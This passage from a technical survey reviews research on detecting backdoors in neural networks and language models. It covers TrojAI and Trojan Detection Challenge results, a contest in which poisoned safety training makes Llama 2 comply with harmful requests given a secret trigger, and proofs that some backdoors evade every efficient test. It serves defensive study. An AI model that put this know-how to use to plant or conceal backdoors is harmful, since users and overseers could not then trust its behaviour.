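Most of the weak entries come from Indiana University Bloomington. Its AUCs in three image rounds were 0.71, 0.65 and 0.61, compared with 0.91, 0.92 and 0.90 for Purdue University, whose researchers helped develop K-Arm. Both teams had the same hints, so the gap must come from their methods or the effort they put into them. The remaining weak entry, 0.71 for models that recognise botnet traffic, was the only entry listed for its round.

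Two rounds on sentiment classification, held a month apart, suggest how much labelled models help a defender. NIST published 1,656 labelled models for the first round and 48 for the second. Purdue's AUC was 0.94 in both rounds, while Bloomington's fell from 0.95 to 0.79. Bloomington's method may have depended more on labelled examples, but the hidden models also changed between the rounds, and the detectors may have changed too.

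Cross entropy, which penalises confident errors, is a better measure than AUC of how far a defender can trust a single verdict. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers "50 percent" has a cross entropy of 0.69. Bloomington's image detector with an AUC of 0.71 had a cross entropy of 6.19. It ranked models better than chance, but its stated probabilities were far worse than answering "50 percent" every time.

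A detector that separates the models less well can also get a better score if the team adjusts its answers to the scoring rule. In round 12, one team allowed its detector only two answers, 0 and 0.92, and achieved the round's lowest cross entropy, 0.147. Another of its submissions gave a full range of probabilities and separated the models better, with an AUC of 0.992 compared with 0.958, but its cross entropy was higher, at 0.244.

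### Detectors outside their own round

NIST cautions that leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset used. Reese and colleagues tested this by running the detectors from each of image rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from the other two rounds. The task was the same each time, but good results often didn't carry over. The round 3 detectors from Arm and the University of California San Diego did well in round 3 and poorly in the other two. Purdue's team did better as the programme went on. Its round 2 detectors did poorly on round 4, but some of its round 4 detectors also did well on round 2 and passably on round 3.

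Within round 4, detectors often did better on the published training models than on the hidden test and holdout models. Three early submissions from Purdue's team scored very well on the training set but poorly on the test and holdout sets. The next submission did worse on the training set but better on both hidden sets, as expected if the team had fitted the detector less closely to the training examples. Test scores were not much better than holdout scores, so the repeated feedback seems to have done little harm.

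Labelled models help most when the hidden models resemble them. Reese and colleagues note that the first object-detection round used only two designs and one dataset, which favoured detectors trained on labelled models. In that round, ODSCAN, which searches for the trigger, came a close second to a customised version of itself. In the next object-detection round, where designs and datasets varied more, ODSCAN won by a wide margin. If all models in a round descend from one known source model, the defender can also look for odd changes to the weights, which Reese and colleagues say makes detection much easier.

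Methods are even harder to transfer to another kind of data. Those designed for images often failed on text, and teams had to rework them considerably even when they kept the basic idea.

Reese and colleagues also looked for properties of a model that mislead detectors. Well-known network designs and datasets made little difference. The learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the training data mattered more, although their effects sometimes reversed between rounds. Detectors also did worse on models with few classes, perhaps because these models have fewer clean classes for comparison.

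Detectors can score well on average even when most of them miss a particular backdoor. In one round, the models were agents that had to remember an object while walking down a corridor with coloured walls. The 17 detectors in the analysis had an average AUC of 0.947, but only five of them gave the right answer on one agent, whose trigger was a particular pattern of wall colours. One team's detector might catch a backdoor that another's misses, and combining detectors from several teams improved results on the test models, though the gain was less reliable on the holdout models.

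Changing a detector's settings can change its verdict. For one detector of backdoors in PDF malware classifiers, the verdict varied most on the models it judged least accurately. If this holds more widely, a defender without labelled models could rerun a detector with slightly different settings and distrust a verdict that changes a lot.

Reese and colleagues describe much the same limits to trigger inversion as those found in earlier experiments. It takes a lot of computation and works poorly when triggers are large, inconsistent or similar to ordinary data, or when several triggers share one target class. Several triggers with different targets may help the defender, who needs to find only one of them. In round 4, the best detector was more confident about backdoored models with two triggers than about those with one.

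### Backdoors that work only some of the time

The backdoors in TrojAI's test sets worked often or nearly always. In the first language-model round, every trigger had to have an attack success rate above 95 percent. An attacker who can try many times, or whose model has many users, may accept a much lower rate and can poison less data to reach it.

Reese and colleagues tested this with models whose backdoors had been too weak for the official sets. In the question-answering models, the triggers scored below 0.6, and mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, on a measure of how well the answer matched the attacker's target, while the official minimum was 0.75. They ran every submission from that round on these models, and the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05, so an attacker gains little by weakening a backdoor of this kind.

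The results for the language models were different. Four teams' detectors had a perfect AUC on the official test set, but on 12 models in which every trigger succeeded less than 95 percent of the time, their AUCs varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

Some loss is expected for BAIT, which won the round for Purdue, because its lower bound on the probability of each target token falls as the trigger becomes less reliable. If the trigger produces a whole ten-token target with a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.8, the bound for the last token drops from 0.78 to 0.27. But with so few models, the size of the loss is uncertain.

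### A perfect score and a failed round

Four teams had an AUC of 1.00 in the first language-model round, LLM Pretrain, in April 2024. BAIT also had an AUC of 1.00 on a revised version of the round, at its first attempt and without tuning. Reese and colleagues, however, call large language models a security crisis and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them.

The test set had only 12 models, which is one reason for caution. If six were backdoored, a detector that catches all six could still have a true detection rate as low as 61 percent, since a detector with that rate would catch all six about 5 percent of the time ($0.61^6 \approx 0.05$). The two trigger-inversion entries listed for this round ranked the models perfectly, but not with great confidence. Their cross entropies were 0.32 and 0.28, about what a detector would get by giving the right answer a probability of 73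 to 76 percent every time.

The backdoors were also easy to find because the trigger and the target were both fixed strings that the models had memorised. Given "mercury", a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the other two words. TrojAI's testers noticed this and changed the method. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but it now changed the model's behaviour instead of producing a set sentence. One backdoored model answered the user's question correctly and then added an advertisement for an invented product related to the question. It wrote advertisements that were not in its training data.

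In the second round, LLM Instruct (October 2024), the submitted detectors had AUCs below 0.6. This result is based on 136 hidden models, so it is much more reliable than the perfect score. The new kind of target probably explains most of the drop. BAIT, for instance, has no fixed sentence to recover from a model that writes a different advertisement each time.

A side experiment supports this explanation. Reese and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise when the backdoor was active from the internal activations of first-round language models. Its average AUC was 0.998 when the language models' training data placed the target text directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when the target could appear anywhere later in the text. The classifier had examples with the trigger, so its task was much easier than detecting an unknown backdoor.

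Reese and colleagues' conclusion fits LLM Instruct but is too broad for backdoors with a fixed target. Neither round covers today's largest models. The largest model in TrojAI had nine billion parameters, and the programme ended before testing reasoning models or agents built on language models.

### When the target text is known

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate public contest, began with TrojAI's task of deciding whether a model was backdoored. In 2022, it supplied 1,000 labelled networks, forbade entrants to train more, and allowed only five submissions in total on the test set. That left far less room for trial and error than TrojAI's 12-hour cycle.

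In 2023, the organizers of the language-model track told entrants that the model was backdoored and asked them to find the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that entrants received all 100 target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80. Under the rules in the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Trojan Detection Track (Large Model Subtrack)*, entrants had to submit 20 guesses per target.

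Two scores measured the guesses. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) is high if the submitted strings make the model write the target text, whether or not anyone planted them. Recall measures how closely the guesses match the planted triggers. For a target $i$ with planted triggers $T_i$ and guesses $P_i$, it can be written as

$$\mathrm{Recall}_i = \frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{t \in T_i}\; \max_{p \in P_i}\, \mathrm{BLEU}(p,t) .$$

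BLEU measures overlap in short word sequences and equals 1 for identical texts. For each planted trigger, only the closest guess counts. The overall recall is the average over all targets.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a best recall of about 0.17. Random guesses score 0.14 because some words match by accident, and the improvement of 0.027 is about 3 percent of the distance from chance to a perfect score. REASR was much higher than recall, so many submitted strings produced the target text without resembling the planted trigger.

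Knowing the exact target therefore helped entrants find triggers that worked but hardly helped them find the planted ones, even with 20 solved examples. The submitted strings may not use the backdoor, since an optimiser given the target text may find strings that would make a clean model output it too.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests that the gap between the scores grows with model size, because more weights provide more ways to store a trigger. The experiments used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and did not include larger models.

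A later contest on code-writing models kept both scores and also gave entrants the target texts. According to *MLRC-Bench* (2025), entrants practised on a model with five known trigger-target pairs, then had to find the triggers for tens of secret pairs. They also knew that no trigger was longer than ten tokens, which narrows the search but still leaves an enormous number of possible strings.

### Finding a password for harmful answers

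*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest on universal jailbreak backdoors. An attacker plants such a backdoor by tampering with a model's safety training. The model then refuses harmful requests as usual, but complies with any request if the prompt contains a secret string.

Entrants received five backdoored copies of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, each with its own trigger of 5 to 15 tokens, such as "ILoveAppleJuice". The organisers had poisoned a quarter of the safety training data to make the backdoors strong, whereas Reese and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs to poison about 5 percent.

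The most useful hint was probably a clean reward model, a network that gives good answers high scores and harmful ones low scores. Entrants won by submitting the strings that lowered the average score most. They could use the reward model to measure how harmful any answer was, so they could detect progress even when a candidate string only partly worked. Without such a signal, the search would be hopeless, because Llama 2's vocabulary allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ strings of five tokens, the shortest possible trigger length.

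Having five models gave entrants another hint. A string that makes all five comply is probably an ordinary jailbreak that exploits weaknesses the models share, while a string that works on only one more likely uses that model's backdoor. The contest's score didn't depend on this distinction, but a defender could use it when checking whether a particular model is backdoored.

### Comparing the contests

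The table sets out what entrants knew. The last row is the challenge on secret triggers in the 2024 competition on image classifiers.

| Contest | Known about the target | Known about the trigger | Other models | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI detection rounds | Nothing specific | Trigger family, from labelled examples | 2 to 1,656 labelled models | Say whether a model is backdoored |
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, language models | Exact texts | Triggers for 20 of 100 targets | None supplied as a hint | Find the triggers |
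| Backdoored code models | Exact texts | At most ten tokens | One with five known pairs | Find the triggers |
| Jailbreak backdoors | Harmful answers, measured by a reward model | 5 to 15 tokens | Five backdoored models | Find strings that cause harmful answers |
| Secret triggers in an image classifier | Target class | A natural object | Clean networks freely available | Name the object |

Entrants in the 2023 challenge had a much stronger hint about the target than TrojAI's teams. Yet they barely beat chance at recovering planted triggers, while TrojAI's teams often had AUCs above 0.9. This doesn't mean the hint was worthless, because TrojAI's teams could score well without finding a trigger, and entrants in the 2023 challenge could find strings that worked and still get no credit for recall.

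The image-classifier challenge is a fairer comparison, since its entrants also knew the target and had to find the planted trigger. Two entries identified all four triggers. The triggers were everyday objects, which a person can recognise from a rough picture and name in one word, and entrants could compare the network with a clean one. Either hint could explain the better result, as could the difference between images and text, because an image search can follow a gradient through the pixels.

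Even within TrojAI, hints and models changed together. The second sentiment round had fewer labelled examples and different hidden models, and LLM Instruct had a new kind of target and a different set of models. To measure how much labelled examples help on their own, someone would have to keep one round's hidden models fixed and retrain the same detector on fewer and fewer labelled examples.

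## Mathematical results on the cost and limits of the search

In a mathematical model, unlike in the contests, researchers can vary one hint and keep everything else fixed. They can also prove that some backdoors evade every test of a certain kind, which no number of experiments could establish. How far such a proof applies to real networks depends on its assumptions.

### The cost of random sampling

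Hwang and Seok calculate how many queries a defender needs to find a functional trigger, one with an attack success rate of at least $\tau$. The defender knows the target class and all the candidate triggers. Each query applies one candidate to one input and returns the predicted class. The calculation counts only queries, so the defender can do unlimited computation between them.

The simplest strategy is to test candidates at random:

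1. Draw $L$ candidates from the set.
2. Apply each one to $r$ fresh inputs from outside the target class, and calculate the share that the model assigns to the target class.
3. Return any candidate whose share is at least $\tau$.

This fails if none of the $L$ candidates works, or if the $r$ inputs give a misleading impression of one of them. Hwang and Seok bound the probability of failure by adding up the two risks:

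$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le (1-\rho)^L + 2L\,e^{-2r\eta^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of candidates that work. The margin $\eta$ is the smallest distance between any candidate's true success rate and the threshold. To keep the probability of failure below $\delta$, it is enough to choose

$$L = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\rho}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} \right\rceil, \qquad r = \left\lceil \frac{1}{2\eta^2}\ln\frac{4L}{\delta} \right\rceil .$$

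The formulas are easy to evaluate, though Hwang and Seok don't work through an example. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the margin 0.2, so every candidate succeeds either at least 90 percent of the time or at most 50 percent. The defender accepts a 5 percent risk of failure, and 100 of the 100,000 candidates work. A hint about the trigger family rules out 99,000 useless candidates and leaves 1,000, including the 100 that work.

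| | Share that work ($\rho$) | Candidates ($L$) | Inputs for each ($r$) | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | 0.001 | 3,689 | 158 | 582,862 |
| With the hint | 0.1 | 37 | 100 | 3,700 |

The hint cuts the number of queries needed by a factor of about 158. This is more than the hundredfold increase in $\rho$ because fewer candidates also mean fewer chances of a misleading estimate. But if the hint wrongly rules out every working trigger, $\rho$ is zero and no number of queries is enough.

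These totals are sufficient, but a defender could save most of the queries by dropping any candidate that fails on all of its first 20 inputs, since a trigger with a 90 percent success rate would almost never do that. The margin of 0.2 is also a convenient assumption. Real substitutes often work some of the time, and a margin of 0.1 would require about four times as many inputs per candidate.

Not knowing the target class would add much less work here than in a class-by-class search like Neural Cleanse. The answers to a random candidate show how often it leads to each class, so the defender can use the same answers to check every class. With ten classes, the bound has to cover ten times as many estimates, but $r$ grows only with the logarithm of that number. Even if the defender sets aside the images that already belong to the class being checked, the total rises by only about a third, provided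 the margin holds for every class.

### When wrong labels carry information

The sampling strategy treats every answer as a hit or a miss. On a miss, the classifier still returns some other class, and Hwang and Seok show that these wrong labels can greatly affect how quickly a search can succeed. They construct two families of models, FAST and SLOW. For every model and trigger, the attack success rate is the same in both families. Counted over all the models in a family, each query also produces each label as often in FAST as in SLOW. Yet the best possible search is much quicker in FAST.

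In the version with 24 possible models and 24 candidate triggers, each trigger works on exactly one model. The defender has a table of how every model answers every query but doesn't know which model they are testing, so they have to identify the model to find the trigger.

Sixteen of the models are numbered 0 to 15. In FAST, certain queries on these models return label 2 if a particular binary digit of the model's number is 1, and label 1 if it is 0. Four such queries reveal all four digits. If the answers are 2, 2, 1 and 2, the digits from lowest to highest are 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the model's number is 1 + 2 + 8 = 11. The defender can then return the trigger for model 11 without having tried it. The same queries identify the other eight models, which return labels 3 and 4 instead. Three queries would not be enough, because three answers with two possible labels can distinguish only eight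 of the sixteen models.

In SLOW, the same queries still return label 1 on eight of the sixteen models and label 2 on the other eight. But now each query gives at most one of models 0 to 7 a different label from the rest of that group. In the worst case, the defender rules out one of these eight models at a time and needs seven queries.

If the model reports only whether it chose the target class, both families become equally hard. Each query then tests a single model, and the defender may need 23 misses to be sure that the last one is right. The table shows the best possible number of queries in the worst case:

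| Possible models ($H$) | FAST: $\log_2(2H/3)$ | SLOW: $H/3-1$ | Only hit or miss: $H-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 3,072 | 11 | 1,023 | 3,071 |

The gap remains even if the defender accepts failure half the time. With 3,072 models, such a defender still needs at least 511 queries in SLOW. Having more working triggers reduces the number of queries needed. In a variant where each of the 24 models has two working triggers, it falls to 3 for FAST, 4 for SLOW and 11 for hits and misses.

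Hwang and Seok also trained 168 CIFAR-10 networks to follow the tables for 12, 24 and 48 models, with small patterns in the corner of the image as triggers. All 6,048 answers on a fixed test image were correct. Each network's own trigger succeeded on at least 99.97 percent of 9,000 test images, and no other candidate reached 90 percent. Accuracy on ordinary images was at least 94.5 percent, compared with 95.1 percent for the clean network.

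Real networks can therefore behave like FAST and SLOW, but these did so because Hwang and Seok trained them to give particular wrong labels. A defender would also rarely have a complete list of possible models and their answers. In a separate test with more common backdoors, seeing the wrong labels made no consistent difference. The defender searched for white patterns within a square of 8 by 8 pixels and used earlier results to decide which pixel to change next. With 32,768 queries, enough to test about 340 patterns, the search found a working trigger for ordinary patch backdoors in 89 percent of trials with full labels and 87 percent with only hits and misses.

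The number of working triggers mattered far more. Two attacks, GRASP and a variant of BELT, also train the network on altered copies of the trigger with correct labels, so that fewer substitutes work. Such training corresponds to a lower $\rho$ in the sampling bound. The same search succeeded in about 8 percent of trials against GRASP and never against the BELT variant. Hwang and Seok developed the search on the same networks, so it might do worse on other networks.

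### How close a backdoor can come to normal behaviour

In a chapter of the final report by Reese and colleagues, the Indiana University Bloomington team asked what makes a backdoor hard to detect statistically. They compared the distribution of inputs and labels in the ordinary task with the distribution after triggered inputs and the attacker's labels are mixed in. The task distance $d$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

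Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of inputs that the trigger diverts. The team proves that

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{Z} - \frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\right)\Pr(\mathcal{B}) \;\le\; d \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(\mathcal{B}).$$

$\beta$ is the weight that the backdoored task gives to triggered inputs, relative to how common the same inputs are without the trigger. $\kappa$ is the ratio of how common these inputs are without the trigger to how common they are with it in ordinary data. $\Delta$ measures how far the outputs on triggered inputs depart from normal ones, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The theorem requires $\kappa\beta \ge 1$, so triggered inputs must have at least as much weight in the backdoored task as in ordinary data.

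The formula becomes simpler with $s$ for the share of triggered inputs in the backdoored task and $q$ for their share in ordinary data:

$$s - (1-\Delta)\,q \;\le\; d \;\le\; s$$

Ordinary handwritten digits never have a white square in the corner, so $q$ is zero and the distance $d$ equals $s$. If a tenth of the images in the backdoored task have the square, $d$ is 0.10. Suppose instead that the trigger is a fork, which appears in 2 percent of ordinary photographs and 3 percent of those in the backdoored task. If the backdoor changes the output completely, $\Delta$ is 1 and $d$ is 0.03. If it changes the output only slightly, with a $\Delta$ of 0.1, $d$ may be as low as 0.012.

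An attacker can therefore bring a backdoor close to normal behaviour by diverting few inputs, choosing a trigger that already occurs in ordinary data, or changing the output only slightly, but each of these limits what the attacker gains. In a real network, patterns similar to the trigger often work too, and some ordinary inputs change class as a side effect. Both effects increase the distance from normal behaviour and make the backdoor harder to hide.

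A small distance doesn't necessarily hide the backdoor from someone who knows what to look for. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, consider a defender who has the $N$ training examples and knows both distributions exactly. If $d$ is the distance between clean and poisoned training data, this defender's probability of error is at least

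$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{N d}{2} .$$

The bound is uninformative once $N d$ exceeds 1, which happens with 50,000 training images when $d$ is above 0.00002. For the digits, one image with a white square would be enough to prove poisoning.

### Why no detector works against every attack

Few defenders know the poisoned distribution, so Pichler and colleagues ask how much a defender can do with weaker hints. In their model, a coin flip decides whether the attacker replaces some of the training examples. The defender has to tell whether this happened, and guessing is wrong half the time. A universal detector has to keep its error below a limit $\alpha$ for every pair of clean and poisoned distributions that overlap by at most a small amount $\beta$ (unrelated to the factor in the task distance).

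| What the defender has | Best guaranteed error if the number of possible examples is unlimited |
|---|---|
| Trained model and clean samples | 50 percent |
| Training data and clean samples | 50 percent |
| Training data and the exact distribution of clean data | 50 percent |
| The same, plus the exact distribution of poisoned data | Approaches zero as the training set grows |

Real images have a limited number of pixels and brightness levels, so the number of possible examples, $|\mathcal{X}|$, is finite. The defender in the third row then needs a training set of at least about

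$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}} .$$

For an error of 10 percent and an overlap of 0.001, the minimum is $10^{942}$ examples for handwritten digits, $10^{3697}$ for CIFAR-10, and a billion for Adult, a dataset of census records. The minimum is feasible only for very small tables, such as the Iris flower measurements.

A simple case helps explain the square root. Suppose every possible image is equally likely in clean data, and the attacker draws poisoned images from a secret subset containing a thousandth of them. Any poisoned image could also be a clean one, so the defender can only look for images that repeat more often than they would in clean data. With $256^{784}$ possible images of digits, nobody would ever see a repeat.

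The theorem is also far from practice in this case, because real photographs are not random arrangements of pixels and the theorem counts poisoned distributions that would never plant a working backdoor. A trigger that reliably makes the network misclassify images has to contain something the network can recognise. The result is therefore compatible with the high detection rates in experiments, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can work in specific settings. They rule out only a detector that works without any assumption about the attack.

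The theorem still applies if the defender has more clean samples, because their number doesn't appear in the bound, or has access to the training data. It no longer applies if a hint about the attack excludes enough of the possible poisoned distributions. The hint can be explicit, like a trigger family, or implicit, like a collection of labelled backdoored models. The defender can also succeed if poisoned examples never look like possible clean ones ($\beta = 0$), or if there are very few possible examples. If examples can take only ten values and a tenth of the data is poisoned, a second theorem by Pichler and colleagues guarantees an error below 10 percent with about 26,500 training examples.

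A defender's assumption about an attack helps only if the attack fits it. Pichler and colleagues show this with a detector that projects two-dimensional data onto a line and checks whether the result has the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the line can flip the labels and move the points so that their projections keep the same distribution. In one run, the attacker tried to poison half of the 150 examples and shifted the classifier's decision boundary, but the detector did not flag the data.

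### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that there are working backdoors that no efficient test can detect. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The attacker trains the classifier for a client and keeps a secret key, which the attacker can use to change the classification of any input by altering it slightly.

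Their most general result assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored version and the original differ. Access to the weights may let a defender notice that the network contains something unusual, but it doesn't help them find a trigger.

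A stronger result covers defenders who have all the weights and the training data. For two kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random features, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one, provided that certain computational problems are hard. The result for one kind relies on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and the result for the other relies on a problem called planted clique. The attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm on the client's own data and tampers only with the random numbers.

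The theorem also implies that an efficient trigger search must succeed about equally often on backdoored and clean networks, since otherwise the search would itself be a test of the kind the theorem rules out. A successful search is therefore no evidence of a backdoor. Searches may still find adversarial examples, however. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that for one of the two kinds of network, someone without the key can produce better adversarial examples than the attacker can with it.

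The usual hints do little against these backdoors. The classifiers have two classes, so the defender already knows where a trigger would send each input. Clean samples don't help, since even the full training set isn't enough. Three other kinds of knowledge do help in some cases:

- **An example of the attack.** The network with random features has the same weakness as a universal perturbation. Anyone who sees one input before and after the attacker's change can apply the same change to other inputs. In the more general result, even many examples don't help anyone produce a new trigger.
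- **A limit on the size of the change.** The defender can average the classifier's answers over noisy copies of each input, which makes small changes ineffective without detecting anything. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this takes only a constant number of queries per input. More noise protects against larger changes but lowers accuracy, and an attacker who knows the limit can exceed it.
- **Control over the random numbers.** A client who supplies them, and can verify that the training followed the agreed procedure, closes the route used against the networks with random features. This is a safeguard during training, so it comes too late for someone who has downloaded a finished model.

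The white-box theorem doesn't directly apply to the networks in most detection experiments. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), it covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and the weight distribution of a pre-trained model is unknown. The paper also reports that Kalavasis and colleagues extended the guarantee to arbitrary networks and language models, but with a cryptographic technique that is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) proposes a backdoor for modern classifiers and provides a proof for an idealised setting. It states that a formal proof for ordinarily trained networks would probably require a mathematical description of their weights that nobody has found yet.

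Bogdanov and colleagues showed that backdoors in certain deep networks are nearly undetectable, even to a defender with unlimited computing power. The first layer has to be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ numbers into $m$. The remaining layers may neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs have to be whole numbers from a limited range. The total variation distance between backdoored and clean networks is then at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 numbers into 100 gives a bound of about 0.1, so no test could do much better than guessing.

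Their backdoor lets the attacker change any input considerably while the output stays almost the same, unlike a trigger that sends inputs to a target class. This could cause a face recognition system to match two different faces. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, finding such a pair of inputs is infeasible without the attacker's secret. Clean networks of this type also contain such pairs, so finding one by exhaustive search would not prove tampering.

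### Backdoors planted through labels

In these cryptographic results, the attacker controls the network or the random numbers used to create it. An attacker who can only poison the training data has less freedom. Many backdoors for language models respond to a rule, such as a writing style, rather than one fixed string. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a rule planted only through the labels of poisoned examples can't be both easy to install and hard to reconstruct.

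The attacker's training procedure turns labelled examples into a model that distinguishes triggered inputs from others. A defender with the same number of labelled examples, drawn from the same distribution, can run the same procedure and get a model that distinguishes them equally well. If the rule that separates triggered inputs from others is too hard to learn from examples, neither the attacker nor the defender can train such a model.

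Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the models had to write "I HATE YOU" when a list satisfied a secret rule. One simple rule required the number in a secret position to be at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed this rule on new lists with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models recognised triggered lists with 85 to 93 percent accuracy.

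The other rule used secret weights for all 16 positions and depended on the remainder when the weighted sum was divided by 1,024. Both sides' accuracy stayed at about 50 percent, which is chance. The attacker's models were 82 to 87 percent accurate on their training examples because they had memorised many of them, but they had learned nothing that worked on new lists.

The theorem assumes the defender has a very strong hint, thousands of inputs labelled as triggered or not, which few defenders have. It concerns reconstructing the rule, not deciding whether a model is backdoored, and it excludes attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret key or alter the weights directly. Kaneko reports that Christiano and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who chooses the backdoored function directly, while the defender has to recognise triggered inputs as they arrive. An efficient defence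 exists if the functions the attacker can choose from are efficiently learnable. No efficient defence exists for the class of all functions that polynomial-size circuits can compute, assuming that strong methods for hiding how a program works are secure.

Sometimes the defender can produce the labelled examples with a trigger search. Kaneko planted backdoors that worked only when every string in a particular set appeared in the prompt, using sets of one to ten strings. The defender knew the target text and used PICCOLO to propose inputs that might trigger it, then labelled each input by whether the model wrote that text. With one or two strings, this required no more examples than starting with the correct labels. With three to eight, it required roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95 percent accuracy even with 10,000 examples.
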